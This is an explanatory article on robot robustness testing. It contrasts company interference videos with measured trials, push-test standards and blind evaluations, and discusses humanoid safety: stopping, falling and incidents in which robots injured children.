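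A robot maker has little reason to film the taped lid. Videos are most likely to show interference that the engineers have already worked on, because the robot handles it best. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that the scene in a demonstration may avoid challenges the robot isn't ready for, and his subtitle advises readers to ignore such videos. That advice goes too far for the Atlas video. Together with the account of the robot's training, the video is decent evidence that a few demonstrations can add a recovery to a policy for a long task, and that the recovery can work on a real humanoid. This claim about the training method is arguably more important than the claim that Atlas can handle surprises.

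Viewers still tend to conclude that the robot can handle surprises, because they judge a human-shaped robot as they would a person, as Jonathan Hurst's remark to Ars Technica about dancing humanoids suggests. A person who reopens a lid after a colleague shuts it would also easily peel off a piece of tape. Hurst has also said that building a robot that looks like a person is easy, but making it move like one is far harder, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

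People are also poor judges of which disturbances are hard for a robot. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, said at a conference that Fortune (2025) covered, "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." A robot with a well-trained balance controller and a narrow manipulation policy may have more trouble with a second identical box than with a violent shove, even though the shove looks like a severe test and the box doesn't look like a test at all.

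### Policies that generalize further

The people who build robot policies disagree about how far today's policies can go beyond their training. Sergey Levine, a researcher at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company aims to build general-purpose models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task. With such a model, it would matter much less whether a disturbance was rehearsed or new. Yet Heater (2026), introducing another interview with Levine, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, says the main difficulty is handling edge cases and learning from real-world experience, rather than getting a robot to do one impressive task on camera.

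In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a model that it said showed a "step-change in generalization". *Media Monitor* reports that the model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training. The company presented this as a sign that the model can combine skills it learned separately. If it can, a robot that has learned to peel off tape in one task and to open lids in another might be able to open a taped lid without a demonstration.

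According to the same summary, even the most advanced robots are highly likely to fail at things outside their training data, and researchers disagree about whether more data will solve this. Hurst considers relying on more data fundamentally flawed, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded with language do not work for robots. The sweet potato example is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, but it was a new task rather than an interruption to a familiar one, and "nearly" succeeding would count as a failure in a success rate.

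### Keeping a disturbance out of training

Testing the robot on held-out disturbances, which engineers don't use in training or tuning, would give better evidence than either side's general arguments. For the box robot, someone outside the team could draw up twenty disturbances, some of familiar kinds and some of new kinds, and reveal each one only when the test begins. The team would report every result, with a separate success rate for each group.

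Such a test becomes less informative once developers use its results for training. Boston Dynamics says that it evaluates its policies on a set of tasks and uses the results to decide which demonstrations to collect next. This is a good way to improve a robot, but if the policy fails on a taped lid and an operator then demonstrates how to open it, the taped lid becomes a rehearsed disturbance. The robot may later open it perfectly on film, but the testers will need a new disturbance to see how it handles one it hasn't rehearsed.

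## What measured interference tests find

To measure robustness by interfering with a robot, testers need to state what the disturbance is, fix the number of trials in advance, count every failure and run the same task undisturbed for comparison. Several recent research papers meet some of these conditions, and a few meet nearly all of them.

Interference tests can easily leave out the comparison with undisturbed trials. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf in 12 out of 20 trials while someone jogs the table. Video of those 12 successes would look the same whether or not the jogging affected the success rate. If the robot succeeds in 13 out of 20 trials when nobody touches the table, the jogging makes little difference and the robot is just bad at shelving cups. If it succeeds in all 20, the jogging causes eight failures.

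### Moving an object while the robot works

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a robot still succeeds when a person moves an object in the middle of its task. The HOST method lets a two-armed robot learn a task from a single video of a person doing it. Learning a skill takes 29 seconds on average and requires no retraining. The robot has a simple gripper on each arm, a camera on each wrist and a fixed third camera.

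The researchers ran 20 trials of each task, varying the objects' starting positions, and people judged success by criteria written for that task. On tasks that needed skills missing from its training data, the robot succeeded 62% of the time on average. They then tested it under different lighting, with unfamiliar objects and in a different scene. In another test, a person moved an object while the robot was working.

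| Condition | Reported loss | Success rate if the loss is in percentage points | Success rate if the loss is a share of 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 62% | 62% |
| Different lighting and colours | 1% | 61% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 4% | 58% | 60% |
| Different scene | 6% | 56% | 58% |
| Person moves an object during the task | 9% | 53% | 56% |

The losses are almost certainly in percentage points, because elsewhere in the paper Chen and colleagues describe a rival policy's 56% as "6% below" HOST's 62%, which is correct only in percentage points. The person's interference therefore cut the success rate from 62% to about 53%, roughly 85% of the undisturbed rate.

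The robot can recover from interference because it keeps estimating how far through the task it is. It compares its camera images with the human video, finds the matching stage, predicts what its cameras should see next, and works out the movements that would produce that view. If someone takes a cup back off the shelf, the scene matches an earlier stage of the video, so the robot can repeat that step without an engineer writing a retry rule.

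Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. If the test covered ten tasks, each average comes from 200 trials, and chance could shift the difference between two averages by up to about 10 points either way. If it covered all 50 of the paper's new tasks, that margin would be about 4 points. The 1-point loss under different lighting is within both margins, while the 9-point loss is within only the 10-point margin.

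The weakest part of the measurement is the description of the disturbance. The results include only the fact that a person physically moved an object, not how far or when. The average may therefore combine very different disturbances, such as nudging a cup 3 cm before the robot reaches for it and pulling it 30 cm away as the gripper closes. Another laboratory could run the same number of trials but would have to guess how far to move the object and when.

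### Photographs beside percentages

*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (Lin, Sachdev and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for ordinary trials but shows interference only in photographs and video. The robot, a Fourier GR1 humanoid with multi-fingered hands, learned three tasks by trial and error in simulation. The researchers then ran ten real trials with each test object, using the best policy for each task. The robot succeeded 62.3% of the time at grasping an object and moving it to a goal, 80% at lifting a large box with both hands, and 52.5% at passing a block from one hand to the other.

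The photographs show the policies withstanding a knock, a pull, a push and a drag, so the robot coped with each kind of force at least once. The success rates add little, because they come from trials in which nobody interfered. Even if pulling on the block halved the success rate of the handover to about 26%, researchers who made ten attempts would still have a 95% chance of photographing at least one success.

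Readers can use HOST's figures to estimate how much interference reduces performance, at least for that robot and that way of moving objects. Someone planning to use the robot near people could start by asking whether 53% is good enough. Lin and colleagues' photographs don't provide a basis for such an estimate, though their robot might be more robust.

Other papers report success rates for some tests and only examples for others. In *FORGE* (2026), researchers tested how well a humanoid performed a task with different payloads, running 20 trials on the real robot for each. It succeeded every time with no load and with 0.5 kg, and 90% of the time with 1 kg and with 2 kg. At 95% confidence, these results support a success rate above 86% with no load and above 72% with 2 kg. The researchers also pushed the robot's wrist with a force of 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag, and dragged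 its body 50 cm. Stating the force and distance gives more detail than most company videos do, but the results are shown only as "representative" sensor traces, in which the robot's errors grow and then shrink again. The researchers chose these traces, so a success rate can't be estimated from them.

*HiFAR* (2025) follows the same pattern for a humanoid that gets up after a fall. The robot got up in all 20 trials from its back and all 20 from its front, while photographs show it getting up despite a push. Researchers tend to count trials of the ability their paper is about and treat interference as an extra. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swung heavy balls at a humanoid as additional support rather than the main focus. This is a reasonable use of researchers' time, as long as readers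 don't give the interference test as much weight as the main result.

### What counts as one attempt

Even when researchers report every attempt, the success rate depends on what they count. In *SwingBot* (2026), a humanoid swings hand over hand along overhead bars. The researchers planned five runs of up to eight swings under each condition. When people disturbed the robot, it completed 26 of 29 swings (90%) but only two of the five full runs.

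The two figures are consistent, since a robot that completes each swing 90% of the time will complete eight in a row about 42% of the time. As with OpenAI's hand and the Rubik's cube, a short film would make the robot look more reliable at the whole task than it is. The researchers report that failures usually came after several swings, when the shoulder motors had heated up and lost torque.

### A carrot beside the cucumber

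*Ego Guidance* (2026) includes counts from tests of π0.5, a large pretrained policy and an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7. In these tests, people changed the scene before each trial and then left the robot alone. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and their own policy, SPAR, on two tasks for a two-armed robot. In the first, the robot moves a cucumber between plates. In the second, one arm hands a flower to the other, which puts it in a vase.

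They then dimmed the white light and added a coloured one that cycled 1.5 times a second, covered the table with a checked cloth, or placed a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot beside the cucumber or more flowers beside the flower. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Condition | π0.5, cucumber | π0.5, flower | SPAR, cucumber | SPAR, flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
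| Coloured, changing light | 7 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Checked tablecloth | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Similar object nearby | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

For π0.5, the similar objects cut the success rate across both tasks from 90% to 35%. If they made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments. The differences within a single column are less certain, because the outcome of one trial changes a rate by 10 points.

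These results support the suspicion that people misjudge which disturbances are hard for a robot. Nobody pushed or moved anything during the task, yet the motionless carrot hurt π0.5's performance more than the flashing coloured light did.

The comparison with HOST also shows why testers need to describe a disturbance precisely. Changed lighting lowered HOST's score by 1 point and π0.5's by 30 points. The policies may differ in robustness, but a colour-cycling lamp is also a harsh version of "different lighting", and the tasks were different.

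The undisturbed robot succeeded nine times out of ten, but this doesn't show that it would follow a moving target, because the objects in the main tests started within a square 4 cm across. Both policies also carried out a full second of movements from each action chunk, slightly more than the 2025 Atlas policy does, so they would be slow to follow an object that someone kept moving.

### Hitting a humanoid with a machine

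Robots' balance has been hard to measure mainly because testers push the robots by hand. Aaron Prather, who directs robotics programmes at the standards organisation ASTM International, says in Robotics 24/7's *ASTM Committee F45 on Robotics Completes Spring Meetings* that "the most common test method for legged robotics currently is a hockey stick." He explains that one tester may push harder than the next, and that nobody knows how to measure the force or keep it consistent.

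Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, hit a robot with a machine instead of a stick. Their impactor uses compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line, and safety researchers had already used it on crash-test dummies. The air pressure sets the ram's top speed to within 0.1 m/s. The team struck Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit from the front 36 times across three controllers while it stepped on the spot. A loose attachment to an overhead rail kept Digit from hitting the floor, so the researchers used observation and motion data to judge whether it would have fallen.

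They measured each blow by the ram's momentum, its mass times its speed, which has the same units as impulse. They argue that force would be an unfair measure because it depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on how the robot gives way. The robot receives an impulse equal to the ram's momentum if the ram stops dead, and somewhat more if it bounces back.

With the controller the researchers judged best, the humanoid withstood a blow of 26.4 newton-seconds from a padded ram while stepping on the spot. An Olympic boxer's straight punch averages 26.5 newton-seconds, although a boxer's glove spreads the blow differently than the ram does. By everyday standards, a humanoid that can withstand a blow of this size is hard to knock over.

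However, the tests did not find a clear limit below which the robot always stayed up. With one controller, Digit recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s, a difference of about 0.01 newton-seconds. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell after a blow at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s. The result may partly depend on where the robot was in its step when the blow landed. Weng and colleagues recorded this but did not try to control it, because they thought it would be unfair to test every controller at one particular point in the robot's stride.

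The manufacturer's controller recovered at 4.23 m/s, which corresponds to 27.1 newton-seconds, slightly more than the figure for the best controller. But it had also failed to withstand 24.9 newton-seconds. A company that filmed all 36 impacts and published the hardest one the robot survived could therefore have made the manufacturer's controller look like the strongest of the three.

Thirty-six impacts are too few to show how the chance of falling rises with the strength of the blow. The researchers raised the pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, to protect the robot, so each controller received only 9 to 14 blows.

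### Fall rates in simulation

Simulated robots don't break, so researchers can push them often enough to estimate fall rates. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated Unitree G1 with pushes from eight directions, each lasting a tenth of a second, with 200 trials at each strength. The robot recovered every time from pushes of up to 100 newtons, and more than 68% of the time from pushes of 250 to 300 newtons.

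Multiplying force by contact time gives an impulse of 10 newton-seconds for the 100-newton push and 30 for the strongest. By the pendulum formula, a G1 can absorb about 16 newton-seconds from behind without stepping. The robot's behavior in the simulation fits this estimate well: it absorbed weak pushes by adjusting its posture and took several steps after strong ones.

*iGPC* (2026) tests whether a humanoid can use its hands to save itself. The researchers pushed a simulated robot twice near a rail and compared a policy that could grab the rail with one that used only its legs. They ran 512 matched trials in each range of push strength, measured by how much the push changed the robot's speed.

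| Change in speed | Falls using legs only | Falls when able to grab the rail |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5 m/s | 18% | 5% |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s | 40% | 17% |

This is a good model for reporting interference because it includes the size of the push, the number of trials, the falls and a comparison. The results show that the advantage of a rail persists as the pushes get harder.

These fall rates aren't comparable with those in *RecoverFormer* because the two papers define failure differently. The robot near the rail seems to withstand much harder pushes with its legs alone, since the strongest push in *RecoverFormer* changes the speed of a 35 kg robot by only about 0.9 m/s. But *RecoverFormer* counts a failure if the robot tilts more than 45 degrees or hasn't settled within ten seconds. *iGPC* counts a fall only if a knee, the pelvis, the torso or the head presses on the ground for three consecutive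 control steps, so a robot still staggering after ten seconds would fail only under *RecoverFormer*'s definition.

Weng and colleagues point out that a simulator often applies a force in a fixed direction for a fixed time, while a real robot turns and gives way during contact, which changes the direction and duration of the push. Simulated fall rates are useful for comparing controllers in the same simulator, but only physical tests can show whether the real robot falls as often.

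### Joules, kilograms and body weights

Physical tests on humanoids report push strength in units that are hard to compare. In *FRASA* (2024), the researchers hit the robot with a weight on a pendulum, released from set distances to make each blow repeatable. The blows had energies of 4 to 7.3 joules, a range the researchers chose to run from mild disturbances to certain falls. Converting energy into impulse also requires the mass of the weight. If the weight stops completely on impact, a 4-joule blow delivers 2.8 newton-seconds with a 1 kg weight and 5.7 with a 4 kg weight.

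One team swung balls from the ceiling at a humanoid robot and described the balls by mass. The robot held its position against a 2 kg ball, stepped back from a 4 kg one, and withstood balls of up to 5 kg without falling. A ball's momentum at impact also depends on how far it descends. A 5 kg ball has about 10 newton-seconds of momentum after descending 20 cm and about 20 after descending 80 cm.

Dividing the impulse by the robot's weight makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. For example, a force equal to 4% of body weight applied for one second gives an impulse of about 14 newton-seconds for a 35 kg robot and 32 for an 82 kg one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses this measure for Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on pointed feet, with more than 300 pushes from all around its body. Bolt generally withstood harder pushes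 from behind and from the sides than from the front, so a video of a push from one direction is weak evidence of how a robot would handle pushes from other directions.

Researchers can also make a fair comparison without measuring the pushes directly. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed a real humanoid, alternating between a baseline planner and an improved one. To compare the pushes, they checked how fast the robot's capture point moved away at the moment of each push. This speed differed by less than 5% between the two sets, so it is unlikely that they pushed more gently with one planner. In one of the comparisons, the robot took 316 milliseconds to regain its stability when it braced itself with a hand, and 384 when it used only its lower body. The capture point check needs only the robot's own sensors, so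 a company could publish it with any shove video.

### Test standards in draft

No organisation has yet finished a standard push test for legged robots. ASTM opened a work item in June 2023, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), with Bowen Weng as its technical contact. Weng said in ASTM's announcement that July that the aim was to evaluate accurately how well a robot walks without falling over (ASTM, 2023). ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists no active standards, and this work item is its only proposal.

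Researchers are already using the draft. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a test in which a swinging pendulum strikes a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot running its manufacturer's software. They scored the robot on how far its resting position and direction had shifted after the blow. Counting falls would miss this shift, which matters because a robot that stays upright but ends up a metre from its workbench may be unable to carry on working.

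The paper's main contribution is a way to learn more from a small number of real trials. The testers start with a candidate value for the robot's true success rate, such as 50%. Before each trial, a computer places an imaginary bet against that value. If the value is right, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. If it does, the testers reject the value. The candidate values they haven't rejected form the confidence interval.

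Simulations help the computer choose its bets, but only real trials determine whether those bets win. A poor simulator can therefore make the interval wider than necessary, but it doesn't make the interval invalid. With 30 or fewer real trials, the method produced intervals about a third narrower than those from alternatives with the same guarantee. Testers may also look at the results after every trial and stop when they like. Ordinary confidence limits hold only if testers fix the number of trials beforehand, which is difficult when each fall might break the robot.

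In July 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 18646-5, a standard for specifying and evaluating the locomotion of legged robots (ISO, 2026). But its scope doesn't mention pushes, and it excludes the verification of safety requirements. A separate ISO document on the safety of industrial robots that must actively balance, ISO/CD 25785-1, is listed as a committee draft.

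The engineering association IEEE has worked on what such standards should cover. According to The Robot Report, a group of more than 60 people, led by Prather, met for over a year and included dynamic balance and responses to falling in its framework. In the 2025 slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement agency NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and others set rules for how robots should behave when they become unstable.

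Testing is even less advanced when the floor moves. *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026) finds that structured tests are beginning to emerge for robots on still ground, but researchers have not settled how to define stability for robots on ships and other moving platforms.

### Blind trials in random order

Even when testers report how hard they pushed and count every trial, their results can mislead if they know which result they want. To address this, Toyota Research Institute, which developed the 2025 Atlas policy with Boston Dynamics, used blind, randomized trials on real robots in its 2025 study of large behavior models. The person running the robot didn't know which policy was controlling it, and chance decided which policy went next.

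Blinding matters because people often decide what counts as a success, as human judges did in HOST's trials. If a cup ends up half on the shelf, a judge who hopes the new policy will win may count the trial as a success. Blinding also stops testers from placing objects a little more conveniently for the policy they prefer.

Running trials in random order protects the comparison against changes during the day. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon because its motors have heated up, as the shoulder motors did in *SwingBot*. If the testers run all the undisturbed trials in the morning and all the disturbed ones in the afternoon, interference will seem to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points even if it has no effect. In random order, both kinds of trial would include a similar share of runs with hot motors.

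An interference test needs a few more precautions. The person interfering with the robot doesn't need to know which policy is controlling it. A computer could choose the timing, direction and distance of the interference, so that the person can't wait until the robot is well balanced. Someone else could score each trial from a photograph of the final scene, without knowing whether anyone had interfered. None of this requires expensive equipment, and a company could film it all.

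### Where the counts and the videos disagree

Measured tests support the impressions that today's humanoids are hard to knock over and that a robot can often carry on after someone moves an object. HOST lost only about 9 points when someone did this.

Interference videos are a much poorer guide to how often robots fail when nobody interferes, and they make the person with the stick seem like the main threat to the task. HOST's robot failed about 47% of the time when disturbed and 38% of the time when left alone, so roughly four-fifths of the failures in the disturbed trials would probably have happened anyway. Lin and colleagues' humanoid failed at nearly half of its undisturbed handovers. Robots like these would often benefit most from getting better at the ordinary task.

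A robot that survives a violent shove can still fall after a gentler one, although the videos encourage viewers to assume otherwise. Digit did so even when the same machine struck it in the same direction. Repeated moderate pushes are dull to watch, but testers need them to measure how often a robot falls after one.

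## Why resisting a person is not the same as being safe

A robot scores higher on a robustness test the more often it finishes its task while someone interferes. That is reasonable if the person is only simulating a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a badly placed box. But people near robots can get hurt, and sometimes they interfere because they want the robot to stop.

Interference videos make it easy to confuse three properties of a robot. A robot is persistent if it completes its task despite what a person does, harmless if it doesn't injure the person, and yielding if it stops when the person means to stop it. A light, padded robot that keeps reaching for a box while someone holds its wrist is persistent and harmless but doesn't yield. A heavy robot that goes limp when someone presses its stop button is yielding but may not be harmless, because it could fall on that person.

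### Pulling a robot back from a door

Suppose a humanoid is about to open a door when someone pulls it back by the shoulder. The person may be testing it, like the man who dragged SpotMini away from a door, or may have seen a child on the other side. The robot's sensors register the same force in both cases, so the force alone doesn't show what the person wants.

If the robot's controller learned by trial and error, its response depends on what the designers rewarded. Suppose it earned one point for getting through the door and nothing otherwise, and has an 80% chance of getting through if it keeps trying. Trying again earns 0.8 points on average and stopping earns nothing, so the controller tries again. It would do so even if the person certainly wanted it to stop, because the person's wishes don't affect the score.

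The designers could subtract ten points whenever the robot carries on against someone's wishes. If q is the probability that a pull means "stop", trying again is worth 0.8 − 10q points, so the robot does better to stop whenever q is above 8%. It will sometimes stop unnecessarily, for instance when a strap has caught on a handle. That is usually acceptable, because losing a few seconds is better than risking an injury.

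To learn when a pull means "stop", a robot needs training that includes such pulls. A balance controller trained on millions of random shoves in simulation has no examples of these, because no person intended anything by the shoves. Training on demonstrated recoveries can leave the same gap. The 2025 Atlas learned to reopen a bin after the lid closed, but in a factory someone might have shut the lid because there was broken glass inside.

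A robot can yield to a person and still keep its balance. If someone pulls it away from a door, it should let go of the handle and step backwards to stay upright. Where balance runs in a separate layer beneath the task, engineers can stop the task and leave the balance running. They can also give people a clearer way to signal the robot than pulling it, such as a button.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

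A factory arm bolted to the floor is fairly easy to stop, because brakes can hold its joints when the power goes off. But a humanoid collapses if its joints go limp, and topples over if they lock while it has one foot in the air.

Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller, which created a new hazard. Their next version had a dedicated onboard safety computer that could step in if the main software made a bad decision.

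That version also had a category 1 stop. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over. Agility still didn't think this was enough to protect people working nearby, so it put physical barriers around every Digit it deployed.

Barriers take up a lot of room. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

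### The humanoid that sits down

On 15 September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. In the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The press release lists the robot's options as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*).

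The low posture is mechanically useful, although both headlines make the robot sound frightened. A robot in that position has little height left to fall and can presumably lose power without toppling onto anyone.

Digit 5 would do badly in an interference video. Anyone could probably keep it from opening a door just by standing close to it, and viewers who had watched Atlas chase a box might think it feeble. But staff in a warehouse aisle need it to stop when they are close.

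The video of Digit 5 shows only that a response worked once, which is the usual weakness of company clips. Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that a robot must first recognise that it is facing "a human, not a stone pillar". The important figure is how often it fails to do so. If a robot misses one person in 1,000 and meets people 100 times a day, it will miss someone every ten days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

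The robot also needs time to react. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds. If the robot takes two seconds to sit down, it has to detect that person nearly 3 m away, which its own cameras can't do round a blind corner. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. The partnership also provides a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot instantly. The robot sits down in response to someone's presence, whatever that person wants, whereas the pendant lets a person stop it deliberately.

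### Rodney Brooks's three metres

Rodney Brooks, who proposed a tougher door test for SpotMini in 2018, advises people to stay at least 3 m away from any full-size walking humanoid. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he explains that these robots balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their limbs. If the robot recovers, its feet push against the ground and remove that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its legs swing freely with all that energy and can badly injure anyone they hit.

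Brooks adds that people who feel safe beside small humanoids shouldn't expect larger ones to be equally safe. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and he concludes that the motors must supply at least eight times the energy.

Scaling a robot up to twice its height multiplies the energy of its fall by 16, because its weight increases eightfold and its centre of mass drops twice as far. Many of the small humanoids in kicking videos are more than half an adult's height, so the factor for them is smaller. A 35 kg G1 with its centre of mass 0.7 m up can release at most about 240 joules by falling, while an 82 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m can release about 720, or three times as much. A 10 kg weight dropped from just over 7 m has the same energy as the larger robot, though a falling robot would spread the blow and only part of it would land on a bystander.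 These figures exclude any energy the motors add.

Even a small humanoid can hurt someone when it falls. Earlier in 2026, a G1 reportedly lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

Good balance contributes to safety. The IEEE's study group on humanoids told MIT Technology Review that physical stability was the main safety problem it had found. But recovering from a shove can itself be dangerous. An 82 kg robot that has to plant its foot 59 cm away within 0.3 seconds moves that foot at about 2 m/s on average. If its balance controller doesn't use cameras, the foot will go there even if someone's shin is in the way. Because the robot steps away from the push, a bystander on the far side is in more danger than the person who shoved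 it.

Brooks also claims that company videos don't show people close to a walking humanoid unless there is a big table between them. The 2016 Atlas video is a counterexample, since a man with a hockey stick must stand well within 3 m of the robot to hit the box in its hands. His standing there doesn't show that it was safe. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the physics doesn't depend on that. The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal also calls legged humanoids less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

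In the comments under the essay, Brooks told another reader that he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell, and hadn't dared go near a walking one since. An unnamed commenter, writing as "we" for Agility, replied that work was under way to expand industrial safety standards to cover humanoids. In the meantime, the commenter said, separating robots from workers was accepted practice throughout robotics. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks replied that all such timelines are conservative "until they are not."

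Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so Agility may roughly keep to that schedule. It is less clear whether this would prove Brooks wrong. Agility defines "cooperative safety" as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance", which is close to his own advice. Brooks was also thinking of robots that can help elderly people out of bed and support people who lean on them. A robot that sits down when someone approaches doesn't meet that need, and Agility says homes will require much more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence.

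### The kick in Urumqi

The G1 that kicked a boy in Xinjiang on 1 June 2026 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) adds that many children were watching from close by, with no solid barrier between them and the robot. The boy's parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

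The claim that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended" has little support. It appears in the subtitle of Prada's article, which names no engineer and doesn't mention the claim again. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot only as a likely G1 and records that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The robot may have performed a stored routine correctly while the boy stood too close, it may have drifted from its mark, or an operator may have triggered the kick at the wrong moment.

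All of these explanations are possible even if the robot kept its balance. If the robot performed the routine correctly, the accident shows that a machine can do exactly what its programmers specified and still injure someone, because the specification didn't account for where the audience was.

The cause of an earlier accident is better documented. In November 2025 a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four teeth. The museum said the operators had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. In the magazine's report, an amusement park manager says the industry has no common standard for such shows. His own park assigns an operator and a safety attendant to every performance and moves people back before any large movement. These precautions would protect children from a robot that can't detect them, but only while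 the staff are careful.

In another case, the robot's persistence was part of the problem. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm, failed to detect the child and continued its routine. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details need confirmation. If they are right, the robot coped with the collision as a physical disturbance but did not respond to the child it had hit.

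### Which safety claims a video can support

An interference video can disprove a claim of safety much more easily than it can support one. Genuine footage of a robot hitting a bystander shows that this can happen, but a video without injuries shows only that nobody was hurt that time. The person interfering in such videos is often a colleague who knows the robot and is using a long stick.

| Safety claim | What a typical interference video adds | What would test the claim |
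|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely falls on people | It stayed up after a few pushes of unknown strength | Fall rates from measured pushes |
| It does little harm if it hits someone | Nobody got hurt on this occasion | Forces on a crash-test dummy that the robot kicks or falls on |
| It detects people nearby | Almost nothing, because it can recover its balance or find a box without detecting anyone | Thousands of varied approaches, with every miss counted |
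| It stops when someone wants it to | Nothing, because nobody asks it to stop | Stop commands at random moments, including mid-step and mid-recovery |

Makers rarely publish this kind of evidence with their videos. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show in 2025 that the humanoid industry was "silent with regards to safety" (Tech Briefs, 2025).

An interference video could easily include a test of stopping. While the robot was reaching for the box again, the person with the hockey stick could press a stop button, and the camera could keep running until the robot was still. Viewers would see how long the robot took to stop, how far it moved in that time and whether it fell.
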